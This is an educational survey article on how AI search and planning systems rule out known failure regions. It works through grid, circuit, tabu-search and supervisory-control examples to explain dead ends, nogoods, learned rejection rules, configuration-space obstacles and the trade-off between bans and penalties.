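# Excluding known failure regions from search and planning in AI systems

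## What it means to rule out part of a search

Many artificial intelligence programs, including route planners, theorem provers and robot controllers, search through a very large set of options until they find one that works. Most options fail, and often a whole group fails for a single reason that could have been known in advance, such as all the routes that cross a closed bridge. Excluding a known failure region means leaving such a group unexplored. This saves computing time, and it can prevent damage when the search leads to physical movement. However, a program that excludes too much may miss the only solution.

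Researchers in several fields arrived at the idea separately and named it differently. Reasoning programs from the 1970s onward recorded "nogoods", combinations of choices or facts that cannot be part of any solution. Some robots have a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that it predicts will lead to failure. A small grid is enough to show how the few underlying concepts differ.

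### States, actions and plans

A *state* is a full description of a situation at one moment, an *action* turns one state into another, and a *goal* is any state that counts as success. Helmert's university lecture course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a toy example. The states are the digits 0 to 9, and the start is 1. The actions are adding one and squaring, keeping only the last digit of the result. The goals are 6 and 7. Adding one and then squaring twice gives 2, 4 and then 16, which is reduced to 6. A sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal is a *plan*.

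A program looking for a plan usually grows a *search tree* from the start state at the root. It repeatedly "expands" a state, which means generating every state one action away. Helmert (2025), in an earlier run of *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that each node stands for a path, so a state that several paths reach appears several times. In the toy case, the digit 1 keeps reappearing because squaring 1 gives 1. The usual remedy is to store each expanded state in a "closed list" and never expand it again.

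The *search space* is everything a program could consider, such as states, plans, motions, parameter settings or assignments of values to variables. *Pruning* means leaving part of that space unexplored.

### A pit on a four-by-four grid

A robot moves on a four-by-four grid whose cells are labeled by column, then row, from (0,0) at the bottom left to (3,3) at the top right. It starts at (0,0) and must reach (3,3) by moving one cell right or one cell up at a time. Every route therefore has six moves, three right and three up, which can be ordered in 20 ways.

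A pit at (2,1) lies on 9 of the 20 routes, because three partial routes lead from the start to that cell and three lead from it to the goal (3 × 3 = 9). The other 11 routes avoid it.

Suppose also that the floor at (1,1) slopes, so that a robot entering this cell always slides into the pit. Twelve routes use (1,1), and six of them already cross the pit. The slope makes the other six fail too, which leaves 5 of the 11 routes that were valid before.

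An engineer who knows about the pit but has never surveyed the floor might add a margin by banning the pit and its four neighbours, (1,1), (2,0), (3,1) and (2,2). Only 2 routes remain, both of which climb the left edge to (0,2) first. The ban excludes the slope by luck, but it also removes 3 valid routes, one along the bottom and up the right-hand edge and two through (2,2).

A program that treats every cell outside its ban as ordinary floor gets these results:

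| Cells it excludes | Nodes in the search tree | Complete routes left | Failing routes among them | Valid routes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| The pit | 42 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| The pit and (1,1) | 22 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The pit and its four neighbours | 12 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Adding (1,1) to the ban nearly halves the search tree without removing any working routes. The wider margin cuts ten more nodes, but it also removes three of the five working routes.

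### Failures, dead ends and doomed states

The *failure set* consists of the states that are themselves failures, which here is the pit alone. Cell (1,1) is not in the failure set because a robot there has not yet fallen, but every action open to it ends in the pit, so (1,1) is an *unavoidable-failure state*. The *forbidden set* is whatever a system actually excludes. Unlike the pit and the slope, which are features of the floor, the forbidden set is chosen, and the table shows four choices for the same floor.

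A *dead end* is a state from which no plan reaches the goal (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, 2022). *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) gives the example of a box in a corner in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The box can never move again, so unless the corner is a marked square, the player has lost, even though the game continues. Both people and AI agents reach dead ends. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that in one puzzle game, 52 of a human player's 69 attempts reached a certified deadlock, compared with 173 of 439 attempts by AI agents.

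When actions have uncertain results, the definition needs probabilities. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) define a dead end as a state from which no policy, or rule for choosing actions, has any chance of reaching the goal. A state from which some policy has even a one-in-a-million chance is not a dead end.

If failure ends the attempt, every unavoidable-failure state is a dead end, but some dead ends are not unavoidable-failure states. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives an example of each. A robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall, will hit the wall whatever it does. A car that cannot back out of a dead-end alley will never reach its destination, but it can avoid a collision by stopping. Similarly, if deep mud replaces the slope at (1,1) in the grid and the robot sticks there for good,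 the count of valid routes is still 5 and (1,1) is still a dead end. But it is no longer an unavoidable-failure state, because the mud keeps the robot out of the pit. An engineer who only wants to avoid wrecked robots can leave the mud off the list, but one who wants parcels delivered has to include it.

For a moving machine, the doomed region can be far larger than the failure set. LaValle works this out for a particle of unit mass on a line, with a braking force of at most 1. At speed *v*, the particle needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so the doomed stretch in front of the same obstacle is half a unit long at speed 1 and eight units long at speed 4.

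Random disturbances blur the boundary further, because almost no outcome is then strictly unavoidable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) defines a state as viable if some policy keeps the system out of failure for *T* steps with probability at least 1 − δ, and as unviable otherwise. The boundary therefore depends on the designer's choice of *T* and δ.

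On a small map a program can compute the dead ends exactly. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) gives a short procedure:

1. Start with an empty set *D*.
2. Delete every action that might lead into *D*.
3. Add to *D* every state from which the remaining actions offer no path to the goal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *D* stops growing.

On the original grid, the first round puts the pit and (1,1) into *D*. The second round deletes the moves that lead into those two cells from (0,1), (1,0) and (2,0). Each of these three cells still has another way to the goal, so the procedure stops. If there were a second pit at (0,2), (0,1) would also end up in *D*, because the new pit is above it and the slope is to its right. The paper proves that a state ends up in *D* exactly when no solution exists from it.

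Most real forbidden sets are approximations because exact ones are hard to compute for large problems. Identifying dead ends is NP-complete in many environments, according to *What Matters in Hierarchical Search*, so no known method is fast on every large instance. LaValle saw no practical way to determine accurately whether a robot with momentum is in a state from which collision is inevitable.

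### Two kinds of error

A *missed failure* is a failing option that the forbidden set does not cover. If only the pit is banned, (1,1) is a missed failure, and six failing routes run through it. A *lost solution* is a valid option that the set covers, such as the three routes that the wide margin removes. An exclusion is *sound* if it provably removes no valid solution. Banning the pit alone is sound, and so is banning both the pit and the slope. A sound exclusion is not necessarily useful, since an empty forbidden set is also sound.

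*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves in general what the third row of the table shows for one grid. An expert who must avoid only the failure set has the same best policies as an expert who must also avoid every state from which failure is inevitable. A policy that never fails cannot pass through a state that always leads to failure, so the additional ban excludes none of the policies available to the first expert. The larger set contains the failure set, so any policy that avoids the larger set also avoids failure.

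*Completeness* is the guarantee that a search finds a solution whenever one exists. (Helmert calls this semi-completeness and reserves "complete" for algorithms that also halt when there is no solution.) Sound exclusion preserves completeness. Excluding valid solutions can break completeness, but doesn't always. On the original floor, the wide margin leaves two valid routes, so the search still succeeds. On the floor with two pits, the only valid route runs along the bottom and up the right-hand edge, and the margin around the first pit covers two cells of that route, so a program that excludes the margin would report that there is no way through.

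If a search wrongly excludes every solution, the problem appears to have none, so lost solutions are harder to notice than missed failures. In *default implementation for dead_ends_are_reliable()/is_safe()*, a developer posting as simon (2026) described a small example in the planning program Fast Downward. The program uses heuristics, functions that estimate the remaining cost to the goal, and treats a state as a dead end if the estimate is infinite. A flag records whether these dead ends are reliable. It was set to "true" by default, even for a component that a user could configure to return infinity for every state. The developer worried that such errors could go undetected for years. A colleague replied that unreliable dead ends are very rare, because heuristics usually solve a simplified version of the problem, and doubted that anyone would encounter this one in practice.

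The word "safe" causes confusion here because papers define it differently. Helmert calls a heuristic safe if it returns infinity only for states that have no solution, which amounts to sound exclusion. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) calls pruning safe if it preserves the cost of the best solution from every state, which is a weaker requirement. All five valid routes on the grid take six moves, so a rule that kept only one working move at each cell would meet this requirement while dropping four of the routes. Eisele and colleagues call every state outside the failure set safe, which would include the slope at (1,1), but the safe set of Qadri and colleagues excludes it.

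Which error to tolerate depends on the consequences of each. Among methods for detecting inevitable collisions, Bekris, in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, distinguishes conservative schemes, which never label a doomed state as safe, from schemes that answer faster but guarantee less. The cautious choice usually leads to *conservatism*, the tendency to refuse actions that are in fact safe. A puzzle solver has the opposite priorities, since a missed failure only wastes time. *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (2023) proves that a pruning rule for partial paths keeps the search complete as long as it never rejects a path that could still be completed, no matter how many hopeless paths it lets through.

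### Bans and penalties

A hard ban removes an option, while a penalty lowers its score but leaves it available, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the pit merely scratches the robot, for a penalty of 10 points, and a coin worth 12 points lies at the bottom. A program that maximises points will send the robot into the pit unless the pit is banned, in which case the robot stays out whatever the coin is worth.

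Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning developers often turn bans into penalties without deciding to. They add a requirement to the training objective as a term with a fixed weight and train on the sum. A language model meant to give no unsafe responses may then give a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness.

There may be no penalty weight that works. In one of their examples, the task is to minimise cos *x*, with *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted point is *x* = π/6, where cos *x* is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x* instead, where *c* is the penalty weight. This curve bulges upward, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range and never at π/6, whatever the value of *c*. The curve's value is 1 at *x*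 = 0 and *c* at *x* = π/2. If *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin *x* is twice the limit. If *c* is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which respects the limit but gives a cosine of 1 instead of 0.87.

In planning, a heavy penalty can be enough to make failure as unlikely as possible. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a traveller who may miss a concert. The traveller stands to lose only the price of a ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection can be the rational choice. Climbers on Everest, by contrast, may regard death as infinitely costly. But if every policy carries some risk of death, every policy has infinite expected cost, and the climbers can't use cost to choose between them. Kolobov and colleagues therefore rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. They also show that a high enough finite penalty leads to a policy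 that is optimal by this ranking.

A finite penalty for dead ends can give a state that can still reach the goal a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose a dead end costs *D*, and a state's only action costs ε(*D* + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is ε(*D* + 1) + (1 − ε)*D* = *D* + ε, which exceeds *D* however large *D* is. Kolobov and colleagues deal with this by letting the agent give up, at a cost of *D*, as soon as the expected cost of going on is *D* or more.

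Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may work better than bans for soft preferences, or where a quantity is one objective among several. Penalties also do less harm than bans when the forbidden set is wrong. On the floor with two pits, a program that banned the pits and the slope but only penalised entering the other cells of the margin could still find the last valid route.

### Forms and origins of a forbidden set

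The simplest way to store a forbidden set is a list of visited points, such as the closed list of a graph search. A logical formula can cover many states at once; Steinmetz and colleagues use an "avoid condition", a formula that must be false in every state along the plan. A geometric shape suits robots, and LaValle (2020), in *Configuration Space Obstacles*, takes the space of a robot's possible positions and removes the region where it would hit an obstacle or itself. A numerical function can give each state a score, with a threshold that marks which states to avoid; for Qadri and colleagues, these are the states that score below zero. A language-model agent can keep a written note, for example "the cell left of the pit is slippery", and read it before the next attempt. These forms differ in how many states one failure rules out. An entry in a list of exact states excludes only that state,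 while the agent could apply the note to every pit it meets, including those where the note is wrong.

People write some forbidden sets by hand. The engineer's margin is one, and users of the planners that Steinmetz and colleagues tested can also write down states they know to be dead ends. A handwritten rule can be sound, meaning that it never excludes a solution. The Witness puzzles, for example, ask for a path along the lines of a grid, and triangles in some squares limit how many of those squares' edges the path may use. A partial path that has already used too many edges of a square can never become a solution, so a search can safely prune it.

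Other sets are proved, as when the procedure for computing *D* establishes that no solution exists from a state before excluding it.

The remaining sets are learned from examples and may differ from what the designers intended. The filter of Eisele and colleagues learns to avoid both failures and regions where its model of the system is uncertain, so it is overcautious at first and excludes less as data come in. Qadri and colleagues studied programs that infer a constraint from an expert's safe behaviour, such as that of a driver who never hits a tree. They show that such a program recovers the states from which a crash is inevitable, rather than just the positions of the trees, because a careful driver stays out of all those states. That set depends on the car as well as the trees, so a constraint learned from a car with good brakes can miss states from which a car with poor brakes is certain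 to crash.

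## 1977 to 1990: programs that record their failures

When a program that tries choices in order reaches a failure, it has to select which choice to undo. The simplest rule, *chronological backtracking*, always undoes the latest one. If an earlier choice caused the failure, the program repeats the failure, possibly many times.

De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) gives an artificial example of how much work chronological backtracking can waste. Three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, can each be 0 or 1. *x* must differ from *y*, and *y* from *z*, but the program can compare two variables only after computing an enormous factorial for each. Testing all eight combinations separately takes 24 factorials. Chronological backtracking takes 14, because it keeps the results for *x* and *y* while it changes *z*. Only six are needed, one for each value of each variable, so eight of the 14 are avoidable.

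The program also tests combinations whose failure it could have predicted. The last column shows what happens if it records the cause of every failure:

| *x*, *y*, *z* | Result | With recorded causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Fails: *x* = *y* and *y* = *z* | Tested; records {*x*=0, *y*=0} and {*y*=0, *z*=0} |
| 0, 0, 1 | Fails: *x* = *y* | Skipped |
| 0, 1, 0 | Solution | Tested |
| 0, 1, 1 | Fails: *y* = *z* | Tested; records {*y*=1, *z*=1} |
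| 1, 0, 0 | Fails: *y* = *z* | Skipped |
| 1, 0, 1 | Solution | Tested |
| 1, 1, 0 | Fails: *x* = *y* | Tested; records {*x*=1, *y*=1} |
| 1, 1, 1 | Fails: *x* = *y* and *y* = *z* | Skipped |

After the first failure, chronological backtracking changes *z*, which cannot help while *x* and *y* are equal. It later retries *y* = 0 with *z* = 0 under a new value of *x*, although that conflict did not involve *x*. The program that records its failures skips three of the six failing combinations and still finds both solutions.

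### Tracing a contradiction to its causes

A program has to find the cause of a failure before it can record it. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976), an MIT memo that became a journal paper in 1977, described a way to do this. Its program, EL, analyses electronic circuits using rules that add new facts to a database when the facts already there trigger them. With each new fact, EL stores a *justification*, which names the rule and the earlier facts it used. An engineer can read the justifications to follow the analysis, and the program uses them to work out why an attempt failed.

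A simplified circuit illustrates the steps. An ideal diode either conducts, with no voltage across it, or blocks, with no current through it. Suppose a 10-volt battery, a resistor and two diodes, D1 and D2, form a single loop, and both diodes face the way that lets the battery's current through. A third diode, D3, sits in a separate part of the circuit. The program does not know which diodes conduct, so it makes assumptions and draws conclusions:

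1. D1 blocks (assumption).
2. D2 conducts (assumption).
3. D3 blocks (assumption).
4. No current flows in the loop (from 1).
5. The resistor has no voltage across it (from 4).
6. D2 has no voltage across it (from 2).
7. All 10 volts fall across D1, in the direction in which it conducts (from 5, 6 and the battery's voltage).
8. Contradiction: D1 cannot block with that voltage across it (from 1 and 7).

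Chronological backtracking would change D3, the latest assumption, and reach the same contradiction. The justifications for line 8 lead back only to assumptions 1 and 2, so the program can store {D1 blocks, D2 conducts} as a nogood and revise one of those two assumptions. A circuit with ten diodes has 1,024 combinations of states, and this nogood excludes 256 of them because it applies whatever the other eight diodes do.

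Stallman and Sussman called the method *dependency-directed backtracking*. It can be used outside electronics. Zabih, McAllester and Chapman (1987) presented it as a general way to prune search trees, and built an interpreter that applied it automatically to programs in a language called SCHEMER.

### Truth maintenance

Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, turned the record-keeping into a general-purpose component. A *truth maintenance system* stores a program's beliefs with their justifications and determines which beliefs are still justified when new information arrives. A belief can also be justified by the absence of another belief, so a program can assume something until it finds contrary evidence. After a contradiction, the system finds the hypotheses responsible and stores a summary of the failure that remains valid after the program drops those hypotheses.

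De Kleer gives a simplified account of how Doyle's system repairs a contradiction. Every belief is either "in" or "out". In the circuit above, the program might keep "D1 blocks" in as long as "D1 conducts" is out. When the contradiction appears, the system can pick "D1 blocks" as the culprit and add a new justification that derives "D1 conducts" from "D2 conducts". This brings "D1 conducts" in and puts "D1 blocks" out.

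The system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which de Kleer found too restrictive. Two solutions cannot be in the database together, so comparing them is awkward. If A and B contradict each other, the program can work with only one at a time, even though conclusions that depend only on A and conclusions that depend only on B may both be useful. Resolving one contradiction can also create others, and a belief may switch between "in" and "out" many times before the system settles.

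### Why a smaller nogood excludes more

De Kleer's assumption-based system labels each fact with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. These labels let one database hold facts from incompatible alternatives without mixing them.

Suppose there are five assumptions, A to E, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. One fact holds under {A, B} or {B, C, D}, a second holds under {A, C} or {D, E}, and together they imply a third. Combining each of the first fact's sets with each of the second's gives four candidates for the third fact's label: {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. The system drops {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood, and {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C} and is therefore redundant, leaving {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E} as the third fact's label.

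A nogood excludes every set of assumptions that contains it, so smaller nogoods exclude more sets. With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ sets, and a nogood of *k* assumptions excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them. Of the 32 sets here, {A, B, E} excludes 4. If the program later found that A and B conflict without E, the nogood {A, B} would exclude 8, and the system would delete {A, B, E} as redundant. De Kleer considered the method practical for 1,000 assumptions, which have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, because most contradictions in practice involve only a few assumptions. The method loses its advantage on problems constructed so that most contradictions involve many assumptions.

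For some programs, nogoods are the main result. LOCAL, one of de Kleer's earlier programs, searched for faults in electronic circuits. It assumed that each component worked correctly, so a conflict between predicted and measured values produced a set of components, at least one of which had to be faulty.

Nogoods exclude no valid solutions as long as the program's rules are correct, and de Kleer notes that even the most sophisticated truth maintenance system finds as many solutions as plain enumeration. But if a rule is wrong, any nogood that depends on it may exclude valid solutions. Deleting such a nogood directly takes a lot of computation, because the system must restore the larger nogoods it replaced and may have to revise every label. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption, R, to any rule that the program may have to withdraw. The nogood is then {A, B, R} instead of {A, B},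 and if the program rejects R, it can combine A and B again.

The assumption-based system suits problems where the user wants all the solutions, or where there is only one. Making it find only a few of many solutions takes extra work, and de Kleer thought conventional systems were better for finding a single solution.

### Tabu search: bans without proof

In many optimisation problems, a program starts with a workable answer and tries to improve it. Hill climbing, a common method, makes one small improvement after another and stops when no single change helps. It may stop at a *local optimum*, an answer better than all its neighbours but worse than some answer further away. *Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) describes a method Glover introduced in 1986 for getting past local optima. The program always makes the best move available, even if that makes the answer worse. A "tabu list" bans reversing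 the last *t* moves, which keeps the program from going straight back.

One of Glover's examples is the problem of dividing weighted items among sets that each have a target weight. In a small version, parcels weighing 3, 4, 5 and 10 kg must be divided between two vans, with targets of 7 kg for the first and 15 kg for the second. The program moves one parcel at a time. It starts with the 3 kg and 5 kg parcels in the first van, which is 1 kg over its target, and no single move gets the loads closer to their targets.

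| Move | Parcels in first van | Load | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 5 | 8 kg | 1 kg |
| 1. Take out 3 | 5 | 5 kg | 2 kg |
| 2. Put in 4 | 4, 5 | 9 kg | 2 kg |
| 3. Take out 5 | 4 | 4 kg | 3 kg |
| 4. Put in 3 | 3, 4 | 7 kg | 0 kg |

Without a ban, the best second move would be to put the 3 kg parcel back, and the program would repeat those two moves for ever. If *t* is 1 or 2, the program reaches the perfect division on the fourth move.

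If *t* is 3, the ban on returning the 3 kg parcel still applies at the fourth move, where it blocks a division the program has never tried. The only move left is to load the 10 kg parcel, and from then on the bans always leave exactly one move. After eight moves the program is back where it started, and it repeats the same loop without ever finding the solution.

An *aspiration rule* prevents this by lifting a ban when a move looks good enough. *On the Value of Aspiration Criteria in Tabu Search* describes what seems to be the most common version, which permits a banned move if it leads to a better answer than any found so far. The fourth move meets this condition because it leaves the load exactly on target, while the best earlier answer was 1 kg off. The paper adds that using no aspiration rule appears to be the next most common choice, although Glover had reported in 1986 that using one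 gave better solutions.

Glover's 1989 paper also describes a rule that can lift the ban on a move even if the move doesn't produce a new best answer. For each distance from the target, the program records the best result that reversing an earlier move would give, and it allows a banned move that gets closer than that. The third move in the table went from 2 kg off target to 3 kg off, so reversing it would lead back to 2 kg off. From 3 kg off, the rule therefore allows a banned move that gets closer than 2 kg, because that move can't simply be a reversal of the third one.

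Tabu bans often cover more than the move that prompted them. In Glover's example, the list stores only the weight of an item and the set it left, so a ban on returning one 3 kg parcel to a set would also cover every other 3 kg parcel. The bans can therefore exclude good answers, but most soon expire. They also need little computation, because the program does not have to work out why a move was bad, or even whether it was. By 1989 the method had produced good solutions to scheduling, route-planning and graph-colouring problems, and generally did better than the alternatives in the comparisons Glover cites. Glover found that a stable range of values for *t* worked well in practice, but had no theory to explain why.

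### Learning rejection rules from failed searches

In the same years, the planning program PRODIGY learned permanent rules from its failures and backed each rule with a proof. It used *explanation-based learning*, which generalises from a single example by proving why the example turned out as it did. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1989), in *Explanation-based learning*, contrast this with methods that look for features shared by many examples. Minton and Carbonell (1987), in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, extended the method to learn from failures and from goals that interfere with one another, as well as from successful solutions.

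Zito-Wolf's review *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (1991) summarises Steven Minton's 1988 book of the same name, which gives the fullest account of the experiments. PRODIGY makes four kinds of decision: which point in the search tree to expand, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to apply it to. A failed choice can produce a *rejection rule*, which removes similar choices in future. The program derives one as follows:

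1. It picks a failed choice from the record of a search.
2. It proves that the choice had to fail, using its rules about the problem area and about its own search procedure.
3. It keeps the conditions that the proof needs and drops the rest.
4. It simplifies these conditions so that they are quicker to check.
5. It measures the rule's costs and savings on later problems, and discards the rule if it does not pay.

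Suppose a program for stacking blocks has tried to put block A on top of itself. The proof that this must fail does not depend on the block's colour, the position of any other block, or even which block it is, so the resulting rule rejects any goal of putting a block on itself. Chaudhry and Holder give this rule as an example in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*.

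A choice often leads to failure only several steps later. The program must then explain the failures at the ends of the branches and work back to conditions that already held at the choice. *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL*, a tutorial slide on work from 1995 by Kambhampati, Katukam and Qu, gives an example from a later planner, UCPOP. If an object must be polished and did not start out polished, the learned rule rejects rolling as a way to make it cylindrical. According to the slide, most branches end because the search has reached its depth limit, which gives the program no failure to explain.

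Minton tested PRODIGY on block stacking, a robot moving between rooms, and workshop scheduling, using several hundred problems in all. In each area the program learned rules from selected training problems, then measured their usefulness on further problems. Minton then tested it on randomly generated problems of increasing difficulty. With the learned rules it ran two to three times faster, nearly as fast as with hand-written rules. It typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. The main rival method, learning fixed sequences of actions, did worse in two of the three areas.

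Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from conflicts between goals. Zito-Wolf cautions that failures may not be inherently more instructive than successes, because the program had tighter limits on learning from successes, and the book does not report how many rules of each kind the program had before it discarded any. The speedup is also hard to extrapolate. Rules that remove choices at every step should save exponentially more as problems grow, but Zito-Wolf saw no clear sign of this in the test results.

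*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) offers an explanation for the difference between failures and successes. PRODIGY learns well when its proofs are not recursive, meaning that they do not repeat the same argument. A proof that a five-block tower can be built repeats a step for each block, and may yield a rule that fits only five-block towers. The proof that a block cannot rest on itself takes one step and covers every block. To test the theory, Etzioni wrote STATIC, a program that derives rules by analysing the definition of a problem area, without solving any training problems. STATIC matched PRODIGY in all three of Minton's areas, so in those areas PRODIGY could have learned the same lessons without first failing.

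### When checking rules costs more than searching

A correct rule can still slow a program down, because the program has to check whether the rule applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the requirement that a rule's total savings must exceed the total cost of testing it. PRODIGY estimated this with a formula:

utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average matching cost

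The frequency is the fraction of checks in which the rule applies. Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to check and saves 60 milliseconds when it applies. If it applies once in 20 checks, the average gain is 60/20 − 2 = 1 millisecond per check, so the rule is worth keeping. If it applies once in 40 checks, the average gain is 60/40 − 2 = −0.5 milliseconds per check, so the program should discard it, even though everything the rule rejects does fail.

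Researchers called the slowdown from accumulated knowledge the *utility problem*. Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, work out when it occurs. Suppose a search without rules visits 1,000 states and spends 1 millisecond at each finding the possible actions. With rules it visits only 200 states, which saves 800 milliseconds, so the program can spend 4 milliseconds per state checking rules before it loses that saving. If each rule takes 0.01 milliseconds to check, the program breaks even at 400 rules. With 1,000 rules and no further reduction in search, it takes 2,200 milliseconds, more than twice as long as without rules.

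Better rules can only postpone the problem. If the shortest solution has ten steps, even perfect guidance can save no more than 990 milliseconds, while the time spent checking rules keeps growing as more are added. Francis and Ram's analysis assumes that checking time grows in proportion to the number of rules. They note that parallel hardware could make it grow much more slowly, so a program with a limited set of rules might never reach the threshold.

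### Limiting and selecting rules

PRODIGY judged each rule by its measured utility. This can go wrong when rules overlap, because a useless rule may be credited with savings that a good one would have produced anyway. *COMPOSER* describes a system that adds a rule only when there is statistical evidence that it helps alongside the rules already in use. *Approximating Learned Search Control Knowledge* describes another system, ULS, which searches for a good set of rules instead of judging them one at a time, and replaces some rules with approximations. An approximate rejection rule may take less computation to check, but the original proof no longer guarantees that everything the rule rejects will fail.

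Chaudhry and Holder argued that the number of rules mattered more than the choice of rules. Their program kept every rule from its first few training problems and then stopped learning. In the areas they studied, solving time was lowest after fewer than five training problems and then rose, so they saw no need for the many examples that statistical selection requires. However, they used only rules for preferring one option over another, and the result may not carry over to rules that reject options outright.

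Other researchers changed the rules or how often a program searches its memory. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* presents a version of explanation-based learning in which using a rule provably takes no more computation than the problem solving it replaces. Francis and Ram favoured case-based reasoning, in which a program retrieves one similar past solution and adapts it. Because the program searches its memory once per problem instead of at every state, a single retrieval could use all 800 milliseconds saved in the example above. The same trade-off later arose in programs that solve logic problems, which learn clauses from contradictions, and many of them delete clauses as they run.

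More general rules would also help, since one can replace several narrow ones. Etzioni and Minton's *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* argues that explanation-based learning generalises only as far as one particular proof allows. If the proof relies on an incidental detail of the training example, the rule includes that detail. The rule is still sound, but it misses failures that a rule from a simpler proof would have covered, just as the nogood {A, B, E} misses combinations that {A, B} would exclude.

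## Forbidden regions in robot motion and control, from the 1980s

PRODIGY could write a rejection rule only after it had failed, but a robot's planner can often compute its forbidden set before the search begins, because whether a robot hits something depends only on shapes and positions. Ruling out collisions this way is enough for a machine that can stop anywhere. For a car at speed, or a factory whose machines break down without warning, failure can become unavoidable well before it happens, and engineers developed other methods for finding the states where this is the case.

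### Growing the obstacles

Lozano-Pérez (1983), in *Spatial Planning*, described an object's position and orientation as a single point in a *configuration space*, which has one coordinate for each way the object can move. Each obstacle becomes a set of forbidden points where the object would overlap it.

Suppose a robot 1 m long and 0.4 m wide slides without turning, with its long side pointing east. Its centre must stay at least 0.5 m from anything to the east or west and 0.2 m from anything to the north or south. A pillar 2 m square therefore becomes a forbidden rectangle of 3 m by 2.4 m, and the planner can treat the robot as a dot that must stay outside that rectangle. *Fast obstacle evaluation of the configuration space for a construction towercrane* describes how Lozano-Pérez split the work into "findspace", which calculates the safe configurations, and "findpath", which finds a route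 through them.

That paper credits Udupa, an earlier researcher, with the idea of reducing the robot to a point, and Lozano-Pérez with popularising configuration space in path planning. *The Configuration Space* (LaValle, 2004) credits Lozano-Pérez with introducing the concept to planning.

If the robot can turn, the forbidden region depends on its heading. When it faces north, the same pillar grows to 2.4 m by 3 m instead. The space then needs a third coordinate for the heading, and an arm with six joints needs six coordinates.

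One shortcut is to replace the robot with a disc that covers it at every angle. This removes the heading from the problem and never misses a collision. But the disc has a radius of 0.54 m, so it needs a gap 1.08 m wide, while the real robot can drive lengthwise through a gap of 0.8 m.

### Events that a controller cannot prevent

Configuration-space planning assumes that nothing moves unless the planner moves it. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), studied systems in which some events cannot be prevented, such as a machine breakdown or a lost network packet. Their controller, called a *supervisor*, tracks the events so far and decides which of the preventable ones to block next.

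Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrates the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Only one of the animals can use each door. The supervisor can close every door except a cat door between rooms 1 and 3. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. The supervisor must keep them from ever sharing a room and ensure that both can always return to their starting rooms.

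Five of the 25 combinations of positions put the animals in the same room. Working backwards from these reveals others that the supervisor has to exclude:

1. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, the cat can walk through the door that never closes and reach the mouse. The supervisor must therefore prevent this combination from arising.
2. If the cat is in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, the cat's exits lead to rooms 1 and 3, and the mouse's only exit leads to room 0. Moving the cat to room 1 produces the combination just excluded, and the other two moves put the animals together. The supervisor could keep them apart only by shutting all three doors for good, and then they could never return, so it must exclude this combination too.

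The resulting strategy lets either animal leave first. Once the cat leaves room 2, the mouse stays shut in room 4 while the cat roams rooms 0 to 3. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays in room 2 and the mouse can use rooms 0, 3 and 4. Only six of the 25 combinations of cat and mouse positions can occur.

The supervisor in this example is *maximally permissive*, meaning it allows every sequence of events that any supervisor meeting the same requirements would allow. Ramadge and Wonham prove that such a supervisor exists. They call a set of sequences *controllable*, meaning a supervisor can enforce it, if an unpreventable event can never lead out of it. Merging two controllable sets gives another controllable set, so one of the controllable sets that satisfy the requirements contains all the others. If this largest set is empty, no supervisor can meet the requirements.

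The guarantee holds only if the model includes every event and correctly labels which ones the supervisor can block. It does not cover speed, since a maximally permissive supervisor allows slow routes as well as quick ones. In extensions of the theory that include communication delays or simultaneous events, there may be no single best supervisor.

Supervisors that work individually can deadlock when combined. Suppose one supervisor lets robot A enter a corridor only after robot B has left, and another lets B leave only after A has entered. Both robots can finish under either supervisor alone, but neither can move when both supervisors apply. Ramadge and Wonham's condition for avoiding such deadlocks is that any partial sequence both supervisors allow must have a completion that both allow.

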